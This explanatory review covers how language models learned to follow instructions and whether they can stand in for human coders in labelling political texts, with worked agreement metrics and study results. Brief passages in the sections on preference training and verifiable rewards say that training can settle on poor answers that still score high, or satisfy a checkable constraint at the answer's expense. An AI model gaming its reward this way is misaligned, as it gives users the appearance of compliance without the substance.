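# How reliably large language models follow instructions when they judge and process text

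## How language models came to follow written instructions

A large language model is a neural network that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a passage continues. In about 2021, developers began training these models further to carry out directions typed in ordinary language, such as "translate this sentence" or "label each comment as praise or complaint". Researchers and companies now use them for work that human readers used to do, such as sorting documents into categories, coding interviews, grading answers and editing drafts. Whether they can rely on the results depends largely on whether the model followed its directions or only did something similar. The way developers train models explains much of where they are likely to fail.

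### What text prediction leaves out

Accounts of how language models came to follow instructions usually start with GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and it learned to predict the next word in text from the internet. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) says that GPT-3 had learned to predict words "rather than to safely perform the language task that the user wants".

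To a model trained only to predict text, an instruction is the opening of a document, and many documents that open with an instruction do not go on to fulfil it. A page with one essay question, for example, usually has several more. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows this behaviour in GPT-3. When a prompt (all the text a model receives, including instructions, any examples and the material itself) asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more story assignments, including one about a child with an imaginary friend. When another prompt asked what a list in a piece of computer code was for, GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options and no answer. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the behaviour, and they note that GPT-3 did answer the code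 question about half the time. So GPT-3 was often able to follow an instruction but did not do so reliably.

A Google model with 137 billion parameters behaved the same way. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) asked it to translate "The dog runs." into French, and it continued with "The dog runs after the cat". Given plain instructions, it scored close to zero on most tasks that called for free text.

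People who used these early models learned to phrase a task as a document whose natural continuation was the answer. To find out whether one sentence follows from another, a GPT-3 user would write the first sentence, then the word "question" and the second sentence, then "true, false, or neither? answer:". Users also put a few solved examples before the task. With instructions alone, a setting called zero-shot, GPT-3 did much worse on reading comprehension and question answering. This made it poorly suited to anyone whose directions consisted of a page of definitions.

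### Instruction tuning

Wei and colleagues built FLAN by further training a language model on many tasks described in words and paired with the right answers. They called this method instruction tuning. They sorted 62 existing datasets into twelve clusters by type of task, such as translation or sentiment analysis. For each dataset, they wrote ten templates by hand, such as "Is the sentiment of this movie review positive or negative?" Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for instance by asking for a review with a given sentiment.

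The test was whether FLAN could handle kinds of task it had never practised, and here the design was strict. To measure performance on, say, deciding whether one sentence implies another, the researchers trained a separate version of the model that had seen no dataset of that kind at all, and they removed the paraphrase datasets too because the two tasks are close. Under these conditions FLAN, with its 137 billion parameters, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had examples to go on. (For each dataset the count uses the template that did best on a small development sample, so an arbitrary wording could do somewhat worse.)

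Wei and colleagues tested whether the written instructions mattered or whether the extra training alone explained the improvement. They trained one copy of the model on bare inputs and outputs, and another on inputs tagged only with the names of the task and dataset. Over four held-out clusters, the average score was 55.2 for the model trained on written instructions, 37.3 for the bare version and about 47 for the tagged one. FLAN had apparently learned something general about reading instructions. Results on unseen tasks also kept improving as they added more clusters of tasks to the training, with no sign of levelling off at the seven clusters they tried.

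Instruction tuning made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen tasks, possibly because the practice tasks used up the network's whole capacity, but later training recipes work well at that size. A more lasting limitation is that the instructions were short, typically a single sentence. Wei and colleagues themselves contrast them with the detailed guidance that paid human annotators receive. FLAN also failed at some very simple tasks, such as returning the second word of a sentence. When told to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question into Danish.

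### Learning from human preferences

Datasets with known correct answers cover only part of what people ask language models to do. When OpenAI's contractors categorised a sample of customers' prompts, 45.6% asked for open-ended writing and only 3.5% for classification. An open-ended request, such as one for a story about a frog, has no single correct answer. Ouyang and colleagues therefore trained GPT-3 on human judgements of its output, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

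About 40 contractors first wrote model answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them, on some 13,000 prompts. Then, for about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine competing outputs from best to worst. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these rankings by giving each answer a single number r. Training adjusts the numbers so that the gap between two answers matches the odds that a person prefers one of them:

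probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If two answers have equal scores, each is equally likely to be preferred. If their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring answer should be preferred in about 73% of comparisons. In the last stage, the language model answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and training shifted the language model towards answers with higher scores. A penalty grew as its answers drifted from those it gave after the imitation stage. This penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates the contractors' preferences. Without it, training can settle on badly written answers that still get high scores.

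This work produced InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When the two models were the same size, people preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included solved examples. The contractors also recorded whether each answer attempted the right task and whether it met the explicit conditions in the prompt, and InstructGPT did better on both.

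Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN data and found that people preferred InstructGPT to that model in 78% of comparisons. They attributed this to public datasets favouring tasks that are easy to score, such as classification. The comparison mostly measured performance on other tasks, so it is weaker evidence against using the FLAN-tuned model to label texts than the 78% figure suggests.

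People's preferences are an indirect guide to whether a model follows instructions. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the model was trained on a mix of differing tastes, and a reader may well like an answer that misses a condition. InstructGPT did worse when a prompt combined several explicit conditions, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France, or when it had to write a summary in a set number of sentences. It also sometimes treated false premises as true. OpenAI said the training "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had, because it used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at the company, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the next word is "very different than safely and effectively doing a task".

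### Rewards from a checking program

Some instructions need no opinion to verify. Whether an answer stays under 100 words is a matter of counting, and a short program can count. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, built a training stage on this observation and named it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. It keeps the machinery of the preference method and swaps the reward model for a checking program. For a prompt x and an answer y,

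reward v(x, y) = 10 if the program confirms the answer, and 0 if it does not,

and training maximises v minus a penalty for drifting from the model's earlier behaviour. In practice the model produces answers to a prompt, the program runs on each, and training makes the passing answers more probable. A near miss earns nothing. In Tülu 3 this stage came last, after instruction tuning on demonstrations and after a round of preference tuning that learned directly from pairs of better and worse answers.

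Lambert and colleagues used roughly 30,000 training prompts. Many were mathematics problems with known solutions. The rest were ordinary requests with conditions from IFEval, a benchmark of 25 types of requirement that a program can check. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), a study of how models cope with growing numbers of rules, gives two typical examples: write more than 400 words, and mention the word "AI" at least three times.

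The first gains on such conditions were modest. On IFEval, the score rose from 81.1 to 82.4 for the Tülu 3 model with 8 billion parameters and from 82.6 to 83.2 for the one with 70 billion. A year later, in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) trained the same preference-tuned 8-billion-parameter model on a larger and more varied set of conditions, and it reached 92.2. However, the training mix included IFEval's own types of condition, and the method can lead a model to satisfy the condition at the expense of the answer. These models are small by the standards of 2026.

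To get that variety, Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 new types of condition. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) reuses them and lists examples such as starting every sentence with a specified word, repeating the user's request unchanged without answering it, and copying the text between two character positions. Few people would ask for these things, and Pyatkin and colleagues concede that their conditions can seem contrived, but a program can verify whether a response meets them.

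A program can confirm that an answer is a single digit, but not that a speech presents climate change as a security threat. RLVR that relies only on such programs therefore gives direct training in the form of an answer and much less in the reading behind it. To get around this limit, *VerIF* (2025) based the reward on both program checks and the judgement of a second language model, which reasons at length before it answers. This widens what training can cover, but the reward again depends on a model that can misread the text. Where good automatic checks exist, RLVR has spread well beyond mathematics. *Chart Specification* (2026) cites uses in machine translation and the analysis of computer logs, and itself trains models to turn images of charts into code.

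### Requests, constraints and codebooks

Pyatkin and colleagues treat an instruction as two things joined together: a task, and one or more conditions on the output. The first is the request and the second are the constraints. An invented example of a prompt with both:

> Summarise the letter below for a member of the town council. Use at most 50 words and write in complete sentences.

The request is to summarise the letter, and the word limit is a constraint. The constraint is verifiable because a program can check it. A summary of 45 words may misreport the letter completely, and an accurate one may run to 70, so success on one part is weak evidence of success on the other. Sometimes the two conflict. Pyatkin and colleagues mention a request for a tiramisu recipe in which no word may occur twice, a rule that would probably make the recipe unusable.

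Judging texts calls for a different sort of prompt. In a text judgement task a reader assigns a label, a score or a ranking to a text according to stated directions. A person who labels texts this way is a human coder, and the document with the directions is a codebook: it defines the categories and lays down what to do with difficult cases. Here is a very small one, again invented, in the form of a prompt:

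> Below is one sentence from a party's press release. Label it 1 if it criticises a named rival party or politician, and 0 if it does not. Complaints about "politicians" in general count as 0. If the sentence praises the writer's own party and also criticises a named rival, label it 1. Answer with the label only.

Only the last sentence is a constraint that a program can check. The sentences before it are codebook instructions that give a definition, an exclusion and a rule for mixed cases. If the model replies "0", it has met the constraint, but nobody can tell whether it applied the exclusion correctly without also reading the press release.

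Real codebooks are longer. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) gave models and people the same directions for annotating texts from 14 political science studies. Their template had seven parts: a role for the coder, a definition of the topic, a description of the study and its data, the category definitions, the classification rules, the wording of the labels, and an instruction to reason step by step.

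A codebook is reliable if it gives the same result whenever someone applies the same rule, and valid if it measures the concept the researcher had in mind. In a study of speeches that treat climate change as a threat to security, for example, a rule that counts the word "security" is perfectly reliable, because any two people or programs will arrive at the same number. But it measures the concept poorly, because it picks up remarks about social security and misses a speech on drought and civil war that never uses the word. Asking coders to judge the whole speech should bring the result closer to the concept, but it relies more on interpretation, which differs between coders. Nakamura and colleagues argue that any codebook that is both usable and valid retains some ambiguity, which leaves some texts open to real dispute while everybody reads others the same way.

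A model that gives a text the same label on a thousand runs is highly reliable, but it may have applied the wrong definition of the category every time.

### Measuring agreement

Studies of models as coders mostly report how closely two sets of labels match, and two measures come up repeatedly.

The F1 score suits cases where a reader picks items out of a text. Suppose a human coder finds themes A, B and C in an interview and a model finds A and B. Precision is the share of the model's themes that the coder also found, here 2 out of 2, or 1. Recall is the share of the coder's themes that the model found, here 2 out of 3, or about 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays close to the lower value:

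F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = (2 × 1 × 0.67) / 1.67 = 0.8

The harmonic mean keeps F1 low when a model guesses many themes. A model that listed twenty themes, including A, B and C, would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.15, for an F1 of 0.26. Swapping the coder and the model gives 0.8 again, because precision and recall change places. F1 measures the overlap between the coder's themes and the model's, and the researcher decides to treat one set as the truth.

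When there are several categories, researchers often compute F1 for each and take the unweighted average, called macro-F1. It reveals poor performance on rare categories. If 90 of 100 texts are routine and 10 are urgent, a model that labels everything "routine" is right 90% of the time. Its F1 is 0.95 for routine texts and 0 for urgent ones, so its macro-F1 is about 0.47.

Krippendorff's alpha deals with a related problem, agreement that would arise by chance. It compares the disagreement that coders show with the disagreement that random pairing of their labels would produce:

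alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1, chance level gives 0, and coders who disagree more than chance predicts get a negative value. Say two coders each mark 10 of 100 texts as positive and have 5 of those texts in common:

| | Coder 2: positive | Coder 2: negative |
|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: positive | 5 | 5 |
| Coder 1: negative | 5 | 85 |

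The two coders agree on 90 of the 100 texts, so raw agreement is 90% and observed disagreement is 0.10. Chance disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the pool of all 200 differ. With 20 positive and 180 negative labels, it is 2 × 20 × 180 / (200 × 199), or about 0.181. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.10 / 0.181, or roughly 0.45. Nearly all of the agreement is on texts that both coders labeled negative. Two people who each marked 10 texts positive at random would agree on about 82 texts.

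Alpha depends heavily on how common the category is. If each coder had marked 50 texts as positive and the two had still disagreed on 10, raw agreement would again be 90%, but alpha would be 0.80.

The same thing happens with real coders. In the human labels that Nakamura and colleagues collected, three doctoral students agreed on 90% of pairwise comparisons when coding for commercial issues, which were rare in that material, and alpha was 0.37. When they coded for gun control, they agreed on only 72%, yet alpha was slightly higher, at 0.41. For emotive rhetoric, alpha was −0.02, no better than chance.

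Alpha is also unstable when positives are scarce, as Nakamura and colleagues note about their own samples of 100 texts. If the second coder in the table above changed one label, so that the two coders shared 6 positive texts, alpha would rise from 0.45 to 0.52. The same kind of change in the balanced case would raise it from 0.80 to 0.82. A gap of several hundredths between a model and a human coder on a rare category may therefore be due to a single text.

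## Three views on trusting models to judge text

Suppose a model and a trained coder give the same label to 85 of 100 speeches. One researcher may conclude that the model reads about as well as a person, because two people would also have disagreed on some 15. Another may object that the model could match the coder that often while ignoring the codebook and relying on the ordinary meaning of the category's name. Someone about to run a statistical analysis on the labels will ask which 15 speeches were labeled differently, because errors concentrated in one party's speeches can make the parties appear to differ when they don't. Political scientists, who routinely write and apply codebooks, have developed each of these views into a full argument.

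### Models as attentive readers

The case for treating a capable model like a careful human coder starts from the claim, made by Nakamura and colleagues, that any usable codebook leaves some ambiguity. Two careful people can read the same speech differently without either being wrong, and coders working through a large collection keep finding borderline cases that the codebook's author did not foresee.

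So nobody can look up the true label of a difficult speech. When a model answers 1 and a person answers 0, either may be wrong, or the text and the rule may allow both answers. Comparing the model with a single set of human labels cannot show which is the case. Researchers used to treat the person's label as correct in such cases. Nakamura and colleagues consider this reasonable for the time, when the alternative was typically a program that counted words from a list. A language model, by contrast, receives the same definitions and exclusions as the human coder.

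They therefore ask whether models and attentive people are "observationally equivalent". To qualify, models working from the same codebook must agree with people about as often as people agree with one another, and both must have trouble with the same texts. This leads to several predictions:

- Recent models should match human coders about as well as human coders match each other.
- Where people disagree about a text, models should disagree more with people and also with other models.
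- A clearer codebook should raise agreement among people and between people and models.
- Crowd workers, whom online platforms pay by the item, should struggle with the same texts but agree less with attentive coders than models do, because they have less reason to concentrate.

The prediction about clearer codebooks is the most informative of these, because better rules should not help a coder who cannot apply rules or does not read them.

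Earlier supporters of using models as coders claimed less. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) gave a 2023 version of ChatGPT and crowd workers the same codebook they had written for their research assistants, deliberately adding nothing tailored to the model. They used the research assistants' labels as the standard of truth and scored accuracy only on texts where two assistants agreed, which removed the texts most likely to be ambiguous. They argued that a model could replace crowd workers, but they still treated trained people as the authority on what a text meant, which Nakamura and colleagues no longer do.

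Törnberg (2023) made a different argument in *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages*. Social scientists had long assumed that only people could interpret text, meaning work out from context what an author means. The task in the paper was to guess whether a tweet by an American politician came from a Democrat or a Republican. One tweet praised "a friend, a neighbor, a mom" who might soon serve on the country's highest court. To identify the party, a reader has to know that Donald Trump had just nominated Amy Coney Barrett. An advantage of this task is that the politician's party is a matter of record, so the right answer does not depend on anyone's reading.

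However, Törnberg's prompt told the model to draw on its knowledge of US politics and make an educated guess. Success therefore shows that a model can apply background knowledge to a text, but not that it can follow a codebook, which sometimes requires a coder to set such knowledge aside. Törnberg also warns that models rarely indicate when they have not understood a task, and that researchers must still check on each new task that a model measures what they intend.

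Nakamura and colleagues also argue that if language models can pass graduate examinations and solve competition mathematics, there is little reason to doubt that they can label texts as people do. This is a weak reason for trust, because a model may be able to apply a page of rules and still not do so when the category has a familiar name.

Their argument that agreement shows validity is stronger. Social scientists have long accepted careful human coding as evidence that a measure captures its concept. If a model matches people as closely as they match each other, and the same texts are hard for both, its labels should count as the same kind of evidence. But this shows only that the model's labels are about as good as the human ones. In their study, the human coders did not train together or discuss difficult cases, because that would have given them information the models lacked. This makes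 the comparison fair, but a trained team might do better than people working alone with a codebook.

In practice, a researcher who holds this view would focus on the rules. They would write a codebook, run several models on a batch of texts, read the texts the models disagree on, and revise the rules until clarifying them further stops helping.

### The written definition and the everyday idea

Two coders can agree closely and still both measure the wrong thing. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) base their argument on how political scientists think about measurement. The loose collection of meanings that people attach to a word such as "protest" is called the background concept. Before researchers can count protests, they have to choose one of those meanings and define its boundaries. The result is the systematized concept, which the codebook turns into rules for coding particular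 texts.

Validity depends only on this precise version. Whether a project chose a good definition of protest is a separate question, and a coder who dislikes the definition still has to apply it.

Projects define "protest" differently. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records political gatherings in the United States, counts activities whose explicit purpose is to express a grievance against a political target or support for one. Its researchers use "protest" as shorthand for everything they collect, including rallies, sit-ins and caravans, and they acknowledge that their scope is broader than the word implies. CAMEO, a scheme for turning news reports into records of who did what to whom, puts civilian action that shows support for its target in a different category, number 05, according to Parus Analytics' *14: Protest*. A gathering of two thousand people cheering the governor outside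 a state capitol would therefore count as a protest for the Consortium but not under CAMEO.

Halterman and Keith point out that other projects use different definitions again. BFRS, a dataset on political violence in Pakistan, leaves out all non-violent protest and separates riots from violent political demonstrations, which CAMEO puts in a single category. A dataset on election disputes counts resignations and complaints by elites as protest, while CAMEO excludes them. These definitions may all suit their projects' purposes, but they should produce different data from the same news.

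Language models are trained on so much writing about protests that they can label many news reports sensibly without a definition. Halterman and Keith see two ways this can go wrong. Researchers often give the model only a category's name or a one-line description, so it has to rely on the meaning it learned in training. Even when the prompt includes the full codebook, the model may make little use of it and still label texts by that learned meaning.

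A high score would not reveal this. Suppose a model labels 100 news reports of gatherings, 90 against a government and 10 in support of it, and treats every political gathering as a protest. It gets all 100 right by the Consortium's definition and 90 right by CAMEO's. Most researchers would consider 90 good, but the model has mislabeled all 10 reports that CAMEO's definition excludes. If supporters of the government hold more rallies before elections, a researcher using these labels would report a rise in protest that CAMEO's definition does not support.

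Codebooks can also draw distinctions that depend on more than the topic. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026), which uses PLOVER, a successor to CAMEO, gives the example of an Algerian activist's hunger strike against abuses by the security forces. The correct label is THREATEN if the activist announces the strike, PROTEST if the activist carries it out, and YIELD if the activist ends it after negotiations. All three reports mention a hunger strike, so a model that relies on those words would probably choose PROTEST each time.

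He and colleagues define rule adherence as labelling by the definitions supplied, whatever the categories' names or order. A single run with one codebook cannot establish it, because a model that follows the codebook's definition of protest and a model that uses the word's ordinary meaning will label most reports the same way. The researcher has to change the codebook and check whether the labels come out as they should. Reversing the order of the categories should not change any labels. If the researcher moves the name MOBILIZE to the definition of protest, the model should label the activist's completed hunger strike MOBILIZE.

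On this view, models should do best where a project's definition is close to ordinary usage, and worse the further it departs from that usage. Their mistakes should lean towards the everyday sense of the word. If two codebooks define "protest" differently, a model's labels under each should be more alike than the definitions allow. Halterman and Keith expect newer models to follow codebooks better, and where a model falls short they recommend training it further on texts that people have coded with the same codebook. They argue that researchers need evidence that a model follows the codebook as well as evidence that its labels are accurate.

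It is debatable how much a failed test proves. Few projects would rename protest "MOBILIZE", and a person who had to work that way would probably make mistakes too. He and colleagues did not test people on the same changes, and they describe the swap as a diagnostic exercise, not a realistic codebook revision. Reordering the categories is a fairer test, because coders have no good reason to change a label when only the order of the list has changed.

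People and models could reach the agreement that Nakamura and colleagues look for in two ways. Both may have applied the codebook, or both may have relied on the same everyday idea of what the labels mean, which people learn from ordinary life and models from text. Since everyone in such a comparison uses the same codebook, agreement figures alone do not show which happened. It is better to revise the codebook and see whether the labels change, because new rules can change a coder's labels only if the coder uses them.

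### Labels as measurements with error

Many researchers do not need the right label for every text. A political scientist may want to know whether one party's supporters post more hate speech than another's, and need the labels only to make that comparison. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) consider this kind of research. They call a model's labels surrogates, meaning cheap stand-ins for the labels an expert would have given. They assume that some of these labels are wrong and ask whether the errors distort the comparison.

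Accuracy is a poor guide to that. For example, supporters of Party A and Party B might each write 1,000 posts, 100 of them hateful. A model labels all of Party A's posts correctly. It also finds all of Party B's hateful posts, but it wrongly flags 100 harmless ones, perhaps because it misreads local slang. A careless human coder mislabels 10% of the hateful posts and 10% of the harmless posts in each group.

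| | Hateful posts | Model's count | Careless coder's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party A (1,000 posts) | 100 | 100 | 180 |
| Party B (1,000 posts) | 100 | 200 | 180 |
| Labels correct | | 95% | 90% |

The model is more accurate, but its labels wrongly suggest that Party B's supporters post twice as much hate speech. The careless coder overstates the amount in both groups but correctly finds no difference between them. Errors distort a comparison when they are related to what is being compared, here the party. Egami and colleagues think that in practice they usually are.

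Labelling more posts would not help. With a million posts from each party, the model's estimate of the rate for Party B would still be 20%, but with a very small margin of error. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) borrows the phrase "precisely inaccurate" for this danger.

The remedy is to measure the error and correct for it. Experts label a random sample of the texts, and the researcher uses the difference between their labels and the model's to correct the estimate for the whole collection. In the example, experts who checked a sample of Party B's posts would find the model's rate about ten percentage points too high.

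Egami and colleagues' method requires the researcher to know each text's chance of being sampled for expert labeling, and no text's chance may be zero. For example, picking 100 of 10,000 documents at random gives each a 1% chance. The expert labels must also be correct. If these conditions hold and the sample is reasonably large, the corrected estimate is sound however biased the model is, and a better model makes it more precise. The method suits a researcher who has the whole collection at the outset, but it does not cover texts from a new source that nobody could sample when the experts were labeling.

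This largely avoids the worry about everyday concepts. Even if a model ignored CAMEO's definition of protest, the experts' labels would correct the estimate to match that definition. Halterman and Keith accept that such corrections work, and add that more accurate labels usually allow more precise conclusions. But the correction applies only to totals, averages and comparisons, not to individual labels. If a model misgrades a student's essay, correcting the class average leaves that student's grade wrong.

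In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) point to the researcher's own choices as another source of error. The researcher has to pick a model, word the prompt, set how random the model's answers are and decide how to convert them into categories. Many combinations of these choices are reasonable, and they can lead to different conclusions. Baumann and colleagues use the term "LLM hacking" for cases where such choices produce a false conclusion, intentionally or not. They define the risk as the probability that a reasonable combination, picked at random, leads to a false conclusion. If two parties do not differ but 6 of 20 reasonable combinations show a difference, the risk for that question is 30%.

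The name alludes to p-hacking, which is trying different analyses of the same data until one gives a statistically significant result. Here the choices shape the data before the analysis begins, so their effects can add to those of p-hacking. Baumann and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat models as "complex instruments" that need calibration and validation, and they warn that statistical corrections can guard against false findings but make researchers miss real ones. In economics, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, similarly set out what researchers need for valid conclusions when they use a model's output in place of an economic quantity.

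Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, also rely on a small set of human labels, but they use it to decide whether a model may replace human annotators. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The researcher sets one person aside and checks, item by item, whether the model's label or that person's is closer to the others' labels. The researcher repeats this for each person and tests statistically whether the model does better than that person, with an allowance for people costing more. If the model passes the test against at least half of them, Calderon and colleagues consider the replacement justified.

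This is close to Nakamura and colleagues' view, since it uses the group of human readers as the reference and doesn't treat any one reader as correct. Calderon and colleagues add that researchers can then rely on the model's labels with confidence, which goes too far for comparisons between groups. The model in the table would probably pass against three coders as careless as the one shown there, but its labels would still show a difference between the parties that does not exist.

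The argument for correction is weakest in assuming that the expert labels are right. Nakamura and colleagues object that an ambiguous text may have no single right label, so a correction that pulls every estimate towards one coder's reading may give a false sense of exactness. They would rather report a range, calculated by counting all the ambiguous texts first as 0 and then as 1. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) partly answers this objection with a design in which a model labels everything, people label a sample, and experts settle only some of the cases in that sample. The correction can then allow for mistakes in the human labels. It still treats the experts' decisions as correct, which is reasonable when coders have made slips but does not help when experts themselves read a text differently.

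### The facts in dispute

These positions overlap a good deal, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about facts. Nakamura and colleagues use a random sample to adjust their ranges, much as Egami and colleagues do to correct estimates, and nobody in the debate recommends using a model's labels without checking them.

Ambiguity is a good explanation for disagreements between models and people if they occur mostly on texts that also divide people. But if models often give a different label where careful coders are unanimous, the fault is probably in the model rather than the text.

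Another test is how labels respond to changes in the codebook. A model that follows the definitions should change its labels when a definition changes and keep them when only the order or wording changes. To judge any failures fairly, researchers would also need to know how people do on the same tests and whether more capable models fail less often.

Researchers who use the labels also need to know how often the errors correlate with the groups or periods they are comparing, and whether the errors are large enough to overturn a finding. If so, they need to know how many human labels a correction requires and how many real effects it would hide.

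## Do models agree with human readers as well as human readers agree with each other?

Several studies measure how often models agree with human readers and how often those readers agree with each other. They find that, on most tasks, recent models agree with human readers about as often as people working alone from the same written rules do. Models do less well in the few comparisons with people who had trained together or knew the subject well. Some of the highest published agreement scores come from tests in which people saw the model's answer before giving their own.

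### ChatGPT and crowd workers in 2023

Gilardi and colleagues made one of the first systematic comparisons. Research assistants labelled 6,183 tweets and news articles, most of them about how social media companies moderate posts. Some tasks were simple, such as deciding whether a tweet was on topic, while one offered fourteen categories for the angle a text took. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5 Turbo, and crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk did the same tasks. On average, ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than the crowd workers'. Each ChatGPT label cost less than a third of a cent, about a thirtieth of the price of a crowd worker's label.

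GPT-3.5 Turbo was a weak model by later standards. It correctly judged whether a text was relevant for 83% of tweets by members of Congress but only 59% of a new set of tweets from 2023, where random guessing would get about 50%. The model repeatedly mislabelled tweets about the suspension of particular users, which Gilardi and colleagues attributed to a lack of examples in the prompt.

They also measured how often two coders of the same kind gave the same label. Two crowd workers did so 56% of the time, two research assistants 79%, and two runs of ChatGPT 91%, or 97% with the randomness of its answers turned down. ChatGPT's higher rate shows only that its labels are consistent. A fair comparison with the assistants would require knowing how often ChatGPT agreed with a single assistant across all the texts, including the fifth or so that divided the assistants and that the accuracy figures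 leave out. The crowd workers are a weak baseline, since they matched each other just over half the time.

### Fourteen political science studies

Nakamura and colleagues designed their experiment to make the comparison that was missing in 2023. They took 13 articles from three leading political science journals and added a fourteenth, on speeches that treat climate change as a security issue, because that concept would seldom have appeared in models' training data. They chose one concept and randomly drew 100 texts from each study, and every coder answered yes or no for each text. The texts included medieval advice to rulers, speeches at Indian village assemblies, World Bank loan conditions and editorials from the National Rifle Association's magazine. The 13 models ranged from Mistral 7B, a small model released in May 2024, to GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. The three human coders were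 the researchers themselves, all doctoral students at Harvard.

Agreement among the three varied widely by concept. Alpha was 0.87 for attacks on an opponent in campaign messages and about 0.74 for taxes and for fiscal policy, but only 0.22 for the enforcement of smoking bans. Nakamura and colleagues therefore divided the studies into two groups of seven, according to how well people agreed. In the group with higher agreement, alpha averaged 0.61 between people and was between 0.47 and 0.64 for people paired with each of twelve models, all except Mistral 7B. In the group with lower agreement, alpha averaged 0.28 between people and was between 0.29 and 0.44 for people paired with each of the same twelve models.

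So the better models agreed with a person about as much as another person would have. The weakest of the twelve, at 0.47 against 0.61, agreed noticeably less, and Nakamura and colleagues are generous in calling them "comparable". In the second group of results, an alpha of 0.28 means that three careful people working from the same page of rules produced rather different data, so a model that reaches this level has met a very low standard.

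The human side of the comparison also had weaknesses. The coders had not trained together, and they had a stake in the result because they co-wrote the paper. They drafted the codebooks with help from GPT-5.5, one of the models they were testing, although they checked the drafts against the original articles. All 14 tasks had only two possible labels, while many real codebooks have a dozen or more.

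Nakamura and colleagues ran further tests that answer some of these objections. For three of the 14 studies, the original coders' labels for the same concept were available, and the students disagreed with those labels no more than they disagreed with each other. The researchers also repeated the exercise on three other datasets with codebooks that experts had written for human coders:

| Dataset | Categories | Alpha among the original coders | Alpha between capable models and the original labels |
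|---|---|---|---|
| Three-category political texts | 3 | 0.45 | about 0.44 (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Nostalgia in political sentences | 2 | 0.56 | 0.54 (GPT-5.5), 0.57 (Gemma 3-27B) |
| BFRS, on political violence in Pakistan | 12 | not available | 0.64 (GPT-5.5), 0.67 (Claude Opus 4.6) |

The BFRS result is the most useful of the three because the task has twelve categories and a detailed codebook. The students' alpha with the original BFRS labels was 0.46, well below the two models' alphas. Weaker models sometimes did worse than people on these datasets. Even for the strong models, a high alpha does not prove that the model followed the codebook. Proving that requires experiments with altered definitions.

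### Disagreement as a sign of ambiguity

Nakamura and colleagues predicted that models would disagree more, both with people and with each other, on texts that people label differently. To test this, they set aside each of the three coders in turn. They called a text clear if the other two coders agreed and ambiguous if they did not, and checked how often each model matched the coder they had set aside. They also measured disagreement among the 13 models on a scale from 0, when all give the same label, to 0.5, when they split evenly.

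| | Seven tasks where people agreed better | Seven tasks where people agreed less |
|---|---|---|
| Models match the third coder, clear texts | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Models match the third coder, ambiguous texts | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Disagreement among models, people unanimous | 0.075 | 0.085 |
| Disagreement among models, people split | 0.250 | 0.239 |

Both predictions held. With three coders and two labels, every split is two against one, so if two coders disagree, the third is always in the majority. The 0.66 therefore means that when the coders disagreed, models chose the majority label about two-thirds of the time.

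Ambiguity is a poor explanation for many of the cases in which a model departed from the human majority, because all three people had agreed on the label. The 0.89 for clear texts includes some cases where the coder who was set aside had disagreed with the other two. Allowing for these, the 13 models gave the label that all three people had chosen roughly 93% of the time in the first group of tasks and 90% in the second. By a rough calculation, an average model contradicted all three people on about 5 or 6 of every 100 texts. These make up between a third and nearly half of all the cases in which a model departed from the human majority. The average includes small and superseded models, so the best models probably made fewer such errors.

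Disagreement among models is a useful but incomplete warning that human readers would disagree. A value of 0.25 is roughly equivalent to two of the 13 models dissenting on each text, whereas one in three people dissents when people split. The models were thus more uniform than people on the texts that divided people, perhaps because the models learned from much the same writing. A researcher who reads only the texts on which models disagree will miss some that would divide human readers, so Nakamura and colleagues recommend reading a random sample as well.

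A test with outside specialists is more convincing because the authors did not supply the human labels. Five political scientists with doctorates labelled texts in their own fields, two in climate security and three in World Bank lending. Each labelled the ten texts on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. The specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time on the first ten and 60% on the second ten, not far above the 50% expected from random answers to a yes-or-no question. Their knowledge of the subject did not settle how to label the texts that divided the models. The test used few texts, all from the two extremes, so it cannot show how common such cases are in an ordinary collection.

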